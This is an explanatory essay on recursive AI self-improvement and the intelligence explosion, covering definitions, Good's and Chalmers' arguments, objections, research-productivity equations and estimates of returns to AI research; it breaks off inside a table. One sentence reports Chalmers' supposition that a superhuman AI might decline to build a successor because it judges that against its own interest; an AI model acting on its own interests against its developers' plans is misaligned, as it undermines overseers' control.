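# Recursive AI self-improvement and the probability of an unrecognisable world

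## What it means for AI to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. It was a thought experiment for decades, but companies now plan to pursue it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes AI systems that write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and companies that aim to automate the rest of the research too. If the feedback is strong, years of AI progress could happen in months. The feedback could also give progress a modest boost and then fade.

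People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the term to everything from research where humans still do almost all the work to research where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. By that definition, it has already begun in small ways, since researchers have used AI to find better training algorithms, to speed up matrix multiplication (the arithmetic that takes up most of a model's running time) and to run experiments on other AI systems. Others use the term only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The broad definition is safer because it doesn't assume a particular outcome.

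In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Usually there isn't one, because a model seldom edits itself and instead helps a laboratory build a different model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which covers the path from human-level to superhuman AI, uses the word only to mean that the process uses its own results as inputs.

### Where the idea came from

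Alan Turing described an early version of the idea on BBC radio in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He supposed that a machine late in its education might examine its own decision procedure and find a better one, and he guessed that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, added the key argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beat humans at all intellectual work could design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and he expected such intelligence to produce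 its successors faster and faster. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about a "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His standard was stricter than the usual one today. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he counted a change as an improvement only if it increased the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task.

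### How a new model is made

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model does well at its training tasks. Producing better weights involves roughly five kinds of work.

1. *Ideas.* A researcher proposes a change: a new network design, say, or a cleaner collection of training text. This step needs people with a sense of which ideas will pan out (the field calls it "taste") and not much else.
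2. *Code.* Engineers turn the proposal into software that runs across thousands of chips. Until recently this took people's time above all. AI systems now do much of it.
3. *Experiments.* The team trains smaller models with and without the change, compares them and extrapolates to full size. People design the comparisons, but the heavy input is computing power.
4. *Training.* The laboratory settles on a design and trains the full-size model, first on a huge body of text and then on problems where a program can check the model's attempts and training can reinforce whatever led to right answers. This step needs data and computing power, and a run can take three months or more.
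5. *Testing.* Staff run the model on benchmarks, hunt for faults and decide whether to release it. The runs use computing power; writing good tests and making sense of odd results still takes people.

The third step is much bigger than outsiders tend to assume. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training a model.

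When an AI system takes over the coding, the laboratory saves an engineer's hours but has to pay for chips to run the system, and those chips could have run experiments. Automation therefore swaps one scarce input for another, and much of the later dispute is about how good that swap is.

### The quantities involved

*Compute* is the hardware and computing time that laboratories use to train models, run experiments and operate the finished product. The world's supply of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

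*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a job took 100 chip-days last year and takes 50 now, efficiency has doubled. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700, but that figure is for one old and fairly easy target. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the size of the model and how much of the training process the estimates cover.

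An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers yield half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory would need four times as many researchers to make twice as many discoveries.

A *capability index* combines many benchmark results into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' fit to Epoch's data implies that each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points.

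### From feedback loop to explosion

With those quantities it becomes possible to pull apart four claims that people routinely run together. Cunningham and colleagues define each of them.

In the weakest sense, AI improves itself through a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output later becomes an input. Most technologies have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time, so we can predict very little from this alone.

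*Automatable research* comes next. It means that AI could, on its own and at the same cost, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. The term describes what AI could do, so it still applies if a company keeps its human researchers, as it might because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is a claim about speed. It means that AI systems suffice to keep AI progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. Take a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. Its algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a month, which is 10 per cent. Some time later efficiency has reached 200. If the monthly gain is now 15, the growth rate has dropped to 7.5 per cent and progress is fading, even though each month brings more than it used to. A monthly gain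 of 20 keeps the rate at 10 per cent, which is ordinary exponential growth. A gain of 25 puts the rate at 12.5 per cent, and the laboratory is accelerating on its own results. In symbols, with $A$ for algorithmic efficiency and $\dot A$ for its gain per unit of time, the condition is

$$\frac{d \log \dot A}{d \log A} > 1.$$

That is just an elasticity. One per cent more efficiency has to raise the rate of further gains by more than one per cent.

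Researchers use the last term, *intelligence explosion*, in conflicting ways. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a feature of some growth equations that mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

Even in purely mathematical terms, the infinite version requires more than acceleration. Ord gives the example $\dot A = A \log A$, where the growth rate keeps rising for ever from any starting value above 1. The acceleration is self-sustaining, yet $A$ stays finite at every date. If the right-hand side is $A^{1.1}$ instead, $A$ reaches infinity at a definite date. A few years of noisy data would not be enough to tell the two equations apart. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since some limit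 would stop the real process first.

The same future can be an explosion in one sense but not in the other. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 99 per cent as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use. Efficiency would then reach infinity after 37.5 years. If capabilities rose in step, that would be an explosion in the first sense, but ten years in, progress would be only about 36 per cent faster than at the start, and most people would not have noticed. Suppose instead that progress runs at a hundred times today's pace for one year and then stops at a physical limit. That would be the most eventful year in the history of technology, but it would not count as an explosion in the first sense.

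Below, "intelligence explosion" is used in the second sense, which captures what people worry about. This definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify how many years of progress must be compressed into how many months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise test for an explosion still needs to be developed.

### Trying the terms on four cases

Chip engineers run their design software on the best processors they have and use it to design better ones. This feedback loop has existed for decades, but it has not produced self-sustaining acceleration, because the elasticity in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has been well below one. Steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

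A model that tunes its own training code improves the process that makes AI, so this is recursive self-improvement on the broad reading. Progress may accelerate for a while. But suppose a training run takes 100 chip-days, half of them in routines that the model can tune and half in work that it can't. If the model makes the first half ten times faster, the run takes 55 chip-days. Even if it makes that half infinitely fast, the run still takes 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". The untouched part becomes the bottleneck, and the acceleration stops unless AI starts improving that part as well. Some routines also have little room for improvement. Code that already achieves half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance can become at most twice as fast.

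Progress can slow down even in a laboratory run entirely by AI. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, written $r$, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose $r$ is one half, so that each doubling of efficiency takes four times the cumulative effort of the last. Doubled efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With twice the workforce and four times the work, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes a year and the third takes two years. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

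Fast progress that depends on buying more hardware is not in itself self-improvement. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and capabilities have risen with it. This could look like self-improvement from benchmark scores alone, but part of the progress depends on a growing outside input and would stop if the purchases stopped. Cunningham and colleagues separately model an economic feedback loop, in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. Such a loop could in principle accelerate by itself. They would call that acceleration self-sustaining, because their definition holds only outside inputs fixed, and chips bought with the proceeds of better AI are a product of the loop. For now, though, outside investors, not customers, pay for most of what the laboratories spend.

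### Software and hardware loops

The last case differs from the second in speed as well as funding. Software improvement means better algorithms, data, code and research processes, while hardware improvement means better chips and more of them. AI already helps to design chips, so both feedback loops exist. Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design requires manufacturing and construction that typically take years. A more efficient training method also makes all the chips a company already owns more productive, while a new chip design does not improve existing chips.

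For this reason, most of the current debate concerns a *software-driven* intelligence explosion, in which software advances alone produce the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Hardware could add to the acceleration later, particularly if AI-controlled robots took over parts of chip production.

Only some improvements can be used "almost immediately". A faster routine for running an existing model can go into use the same day, but a new model has to wait for its training run. That sets a minimum of months for each trip around the loop, unless laboratories find ways around it, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training. Ord calls the time for one trip the *generation time* and shows that if it is fixed, only finitely many rounds of improvement can happen before any given date, so growth can't reach infinity however large each improvement is. Infinite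 growth would require the generation time to shrink towards zero. Compressing years of progress into months demands far less, but it still requires a short generation time or large gains in each round.

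## The argument that automated research would speed itself up

Good's argument of 1965 takes up only a few lines, and most later versions keep its structure. As a list of premises it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
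4. Each of those machines could design a better one in turn.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

As Ord notes, Good left implicit the claim that the process repeats, but it is easier to defend than it looks. If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, then it is something humans can design. A machine that can improve on every human design can therefore design something better than itself.

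The argument's weak point is the next step, from an endless line of better machines to accelerating progress. Good's premises can all hold while progress slows down, because "better" doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a case in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that line surpasses its maker and the line never ends, yet the gains total only about 21 per cent. The improvements may also stay large but take longer and longer, as in the AI-run laboratory with an $r$ of one half.

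### What would have to be true

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses *AI* for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
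- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on the bolder forecasts. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers bases his argument that AI will arrive partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to do it faster. Whether AI then leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods don't lead there. For example, past a certain point, making a simulation of a human brain more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent. But engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works, so an AI built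 by programming or machine learning should soon have a more intelligent successor.

For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers reuses Good's argument and adds an assumption that Good left out, the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best they could design. After 49 repetitions, intelligence has grown a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

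Even then, growth is only exponential if every generation adds 10 per cent and takes the same time. For growth to be faster than exponential, the generations have to get shorter. Chalmers explains how they could with the *speed explosion*, an idea that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the work after that six months, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings would take four years, even if the designers never became any cleverer.

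Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, which many psychologists and philosophers doubt exists. It needs some ability that amplifies itself, meaning that increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming is a plausible candidate, but programs that write ever better programs might not get better at science or diplomacy, and abilities like those are why people care about an intelligence explosion. Chalmers suspects, without proof, that enough abilities would improve together to make the result interesting.

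Of the ways the thesis itself could fail, he takes diminishing returns most seriously. He thinks it less likely that human intelligence is near a ceiling, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one. Overall, he guesses that the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, governments might forbid them, or an AI+ might see that a more capable successor is not in its own interest. War, disaster or a shortage of resources could also stop the process. None of these obstacles would show that the feedback is weak.

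### Objections to the growth assumptions

Chalmers has little evidence for proportionality. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that gains would continue over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms succeed, so the proportionality thesis remains a conjecture.

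Thorstad then gives five general reasons to doubt that growth would be fast enough. He is arguing against a strong hypothesis, that intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Compressing a few years of AI progress into a few months would require much less, so an objection can refute the strong hypothesis without ruling out the weaker one.

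Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that accelerating growth seldom lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that, if the pattern continued, it would become infinite by 2026. The projections he cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who extends a steep curve. But the best current argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a standard economic equation for research, which already includes diminishing returns, and changes only the assumption about who does the research. That makes the claim less extraordinary, and the dispute is then about the sizes of two numbers.

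Thorstad's next reason is that research has diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject matter.

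Thorstad uses the semiconductor figures effectively against a model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. The model assumes that each gain makes the next one easier. Bostrom supports this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, but the effort was far from constant.

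The same figures show that diminishing returns don't settle whether automated research would speed itself up. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, a gain of more than two million-fold. The research effort needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold, so it doubled about four times. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips got better. The designers were people, so their number didn't grow in step with chip capacity. If it had doubled every time capacity did, the workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty. The numbers for AI software may be quite different, but the comparison is still between growth in the research workforce and growth in the difficulty of research.

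A separate objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the slow parts may not stay slow. But a tenfold speed-up would still put a decade of progress into a year, which Ord considers dangerously fast even if the pace never rose again. Which parts of AI research resist acceleration, and how much, is an empirical question that has to wait for the evidence on the strength of the feedback.

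Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits, which are certain to matter eventually. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, denser circuits run hotter, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But a lot of growth can happen before a process reaches its limit. A software-driven explosion would also use existing chips, so it wouldn't need smaller transistors. Its limit is how much more efficient AI software could become on the same hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to that limit as a separate parameter in its model.

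The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that engineers improve. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Ord's discussion of measurement offers an answer for chess and Go, where players' strength is measured on the Elo scale. This scale is logarithmic, with every extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither Elo nor odds is obviously the correct scale, so the chess record doesn't settle whether intelligence lags behind computing power. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument may succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

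### The condition that decides the matter

One way to avoid measuring intelligence is to ask whether research would speed up if AI systems that already do it as well as people became cheaper to run but never cleverer.

The economist Charles Jones published a standard equation for research in 1995. With $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ for its gain per unit of time and $R$ for research effort, and leaving out a constant, it is

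$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If $\lambda = 0.5$, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ describes how ideas get harder to find. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

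$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a team of fixed size that raised efficiency by 10 per cent a month would raise it by 5 per cent a month once efficiency had doubled. With a larger $\beta$, the growth rate would fall more steeply.

To keep the growth rate constant, $R^{\lambda}$ has to grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$. A doubling of research effort therefore pays for $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is the returns to research effort:

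$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The semiconductor figures, with 21 doublings of capacity for about four of effort, correspond to an $r$ of roughly 5.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubled efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Replacing $R$ with $A$ gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

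Progress enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate through $\lambda$, but it also uses up ideas, which lowers the growth rate through $\beta$. Whether growth speeds up depends on which exponent is larger.

- If $r$ is below 1, ideas get harder faster than the workforce can make up for. The growth rate falls and progress fades, even with research fully automated.
- If $r$ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.
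- If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises with every gain. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

It is also the elasticity test that Cunningham and colleagues use, since the exponent on $A$ in the equation for $\dot A$ has become $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for that exponent, so his values differ from the ones here, though the threshold is in the same place.)

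Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time to the next doubling by $2^{\beta-\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling that takes six months, the three cases look like this:

| $r$ | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | about 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | about 26 months |

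The ratio $r$ determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the pace also depends on $\lambda$. With $r$ at 1.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, successive doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, a much gentler acceleration than with $\lambda = 1$. Near the threshold, the two directions are hard to distinguish early on. With $\lambda = 1$, doublings take 6, 5.8, 5.6 and 5.4 months if $r$ is 1.05, and 6, 6.2, 6.5 and 6.7 months if $r$ is 0.95. After two years, an observer with ordinary measurement error would struggle to tell which process was speeding up and which was slowing down.

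The derivation makes three strong simplifications. It assumes that AI does all the research, because any task left to people would not scale with efficiency. It treats researchers as the only input, although real research also needs compute for experiments. It also assumes that the AI researchers become more numerous but no more capable. Ord says that this makes it a model of a *labour explosion*, and he regards it as something like a lower bound, because a laboratory could spend its gains on cleverer systems instead of more numerous ones, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. His argument is fair, but it applies only to the last simplification. The first two make the model too optimistic about acceleration.

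### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In the example with $r = 1.5$, each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings therefore takes about 29 months in total, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency.

The later doublings show how little this means. The fiftieth would take about three minutes and the hundredth about two milliseconds. A laboratory would have to think of an improvement, write the code, test it and put it into use within that time. The equation describes how research output depends on effort when research is possible. It includes no minimum time for an experiment and no maximum efficiency for a program, so it keeps producing shorter doublings long after either limit would have stopped the real process.

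Ord explains that people who use such equations claim something more modest. They think the curve could fit well over a large range of capabilities before it breaks down, and would predict growth in that range better than an exponential would. Biologists likewise use exponential growth to describe the early spread of bacteria in a dish very well, although no one expects the bacteria to grow without limit. The ten doublings in the table depend on whether $r$ stays at 1.5 for 26 months, so the formula's value at 29 months is irrelevant to them.

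Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its average working time between failures, which grows without limit as the machine approaches perfect reliability. At 100 per cent reliability it is infinite, though the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Ord warns that the same applies to the *time horizon*, a popular measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on the sort of task in METR's test, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

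### The possible shapes of acceleration

The equation above has an exponent in it because exponents are convenient. Ord asks what happens without that restriction. Let the gain per unit of time be any positive function of current capability, $\dot A = f(A)$. Climbing a small distance $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the time needed to climb from the starting value $A_0$ all the way to infinity is

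$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

If this integral is finite, there is a finite-time singularity; otherwise, $A$ stays finite at every date, however steep the curve becomes. Growth of the form $A \log A$ makes the integral infinite, so $A$ stays finite. Ord suggests that such growth could occur if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. But with a smooth equation like this, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow, and a little duplicated effort would move a real process out of it.

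When improvements arrive in separate rounds of fixed length, a singularity is impossible, but AI might also shorten the rounds. Ord proves that a singularity then occurs if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound as the rounds go on. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 24 months. If the $n$th round takes $12/n$ months, the rounds also keep getting shorter (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), but their total is infinite.

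The size of the gains has little effect on whether a singularity occurs. Adding the same fixed amount of capability each round would produce one if the rounds keep halving in length, but even huge and growing gains would not if the rounds take $12/n$ months. This is why Ord thinks acceleration without a singularity is the normal case. The length of a round probably can't approach zero, so a literal singularity is close to impossible, but growth can still be faster than exponential for as long as the rounds keep getting shorter or the proportional gains keep getting larger.

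He thinks the following sequence is plausible. Progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. Automation then cuts the generation time, and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the generation time stops falling. New chip-making techniques take decades, new training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model, which tells it how to go about a task, can take seconds. But a model that rewrites only that software would soon run out of improvements. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress continues as a much faster exponential, then slows as capability nears a limit. In this sequence, the growth rate rises only during the transition between the two exponentials, and the important unknown is how much faster the second would be.

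Past data cannot show whether capability will reach infinity in finite time, because that depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. An economist who fitted a power law to these figures would forecast a singularity. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, capability grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and is finite at every date. An elasticity above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, though Ord calls that evidence limited. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

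### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Most people would take very rapid progress in AI as a sign that the feedback loop had taken hold. The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that this is a mistake, and he borrows a tool from the study of epidemics to explain why. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, whatever the number of patients today. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI research:

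$$\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction $\chi$ is the part of that benefit that survives testing, human review and integration into the next system, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effects of an improvement die away if the result is below 1, but grow from one development cycle to the next if it is above 1, because each improvement then leads to enough further improvement to outweigh the added difficulty.

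Burtsev's number is closely related to $r$. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency, every benefit survives ($\chi = 1$) and there is no delay, then $a$ is $\lambda$, $\sigma$ is $\beta$, and his number is exactly $\lambda/\beta$. His version also accounts for benefits that are lost. An AI system might produce thousands of promising changes to a training program, but if the staff can check only a few, $\chi$ is small and the loop stays weak.

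The ratio does not include the amount of research being done. More chips, money or staff make everything happen sooner, including the exhaustion of easy ideas. If the laboratory in the table with $r = 0.7$ had twice as many chips, its doublings would take 3, 4.0, 5.4 and 7.3 months. The laboratory with $r = 1.5$ takes 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months. The better-equipped laboratory would complete its third doubling after about 12 months, while the other would need more than 14. For the first year, the laboratory that is slowing down would be ahead, and could look like the one whose progress is accelerating. The other would overtake it only during the fourth doubling.

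Delay can also hide the difference. If an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research, and the reproduction number is 2, a small lead can at most double every half-year. More chips can't speed this up unless they also shorten the cycle. When the number is just above 1, growth is even slower and can look like an ordinary good year.

Burtsev runs the model with a fixed ceiling on capability, so research gets harder as AI approaches it. He puts human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superhuman AI four-fifths of the way, and sets the pace so that without feedback the two would arrive after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback they arrive after about 21 and 74 years, even though the reproduction number never reaches 1, so feedback can save decades without amplifying itself. With the strongest feedback he tries, human-level AI arrives after 4.5 years and superhuman AI less than six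 months later. In the runs where the reproduction number rises above 1, the growing difficulty eventually brings it back below 1 and ends the amplification, unless a new discovery raises the ceiling.

These dates are illustrations. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, and he says that no direct measurements constrain them. The distinction between speed and amplification doesn't depend on those choices, but it does assume that extra compute leaves the feedback unchanged. Burtsev allows that more compute could also shorten the development cycle or help more improvements survive testing, in which case spending would affect both speed and amplification.

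His model also applies to several laboratories at once. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads, after allowing for rising difficulty, to further improvements 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other, which benefits through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. If the laboratories were isolated, the gains at each would fade away. When they are connected, each round of improvement across the pair is 1.1 times as large as the last, so the gains grow. Measuring the feedback inside each laboratory separately would miss this growth, because neither result would be above the threshold.

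## How strong the feedback is and what could limit it

Nobody has measured $r$ for AI systems that do research, because people still direct AI research. Economists instead estimate it from the history of human research, and assume that a problem is equally hard for people and AI systems.

### Estimates from past research

Chan and colleagues cite the standard history, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, as evidence that research has become harder in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. From the software results in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), Cunningham and colleagues infer that software progress would also slow down if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model to AI research and, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter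 if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, concluded that ideas there are probably getting harder to find too.

All of this is evidence that $\beta$ is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. The main estimates for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report wide 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The central values all point to acceleration, but in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

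The data have problems that the intervals don't capture. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field. If efficiency doubled three times while the number of authors doubled twice, the estimated $r$ would be 1.5. But if progress also depended on a faster-growing neighbouring field, and total effort doubled three times, the true $r$ would be only 1. Counting too many fields can also bias the estimate, in either direction.

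A more serious problem is that compute was growing quickly throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may have needed the extra chips, which a software-driven explosion would not have. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias estimates of $r$ upwards. They also list reasons why the true value could be higher, including that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. All the estimates for AI measure how efficiently a laboratory can *train* a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently it can *run* one. Nobody knows whether $r$ is similar for the two.

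### A tenfold faster pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues work out what such values would mean if AI did all the research. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.4. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. They start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, round up to nine doublings and add up the series:

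$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

At the end of it, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Doubling efficiency 8.5 times is a 360-fold gain. If each doubling adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as doubling training compute does, the total is 38 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

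The calculation assumes that compute and data never limit the research, that the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, and that $r$ stays constant over the whole 360-fold range. Some of its inputs also favour fast progress. A doubling every 4.5 months means that efficiency grows more than sixfold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues use threefold. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and also made each other more productive.

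Changing these inputs changes the answer quite a bit:

| Assumptions | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1.40$, $r = 1.4$, first doubling in 4.5 months (Chan and colleagues) | 17 months |
| The same, with $\lambda = 1$ | 23 months |
| The same, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 44 months |
| $\lambda = 1.40$, $r = 1.2$ | 27 months |
| $\lambda = 1.40$, $r = 1.4$, efficiency at first triples each year | 29 months |
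| $\lambda = 1$, $r = 1.4$, efficiency at first triples each year | 39 months |

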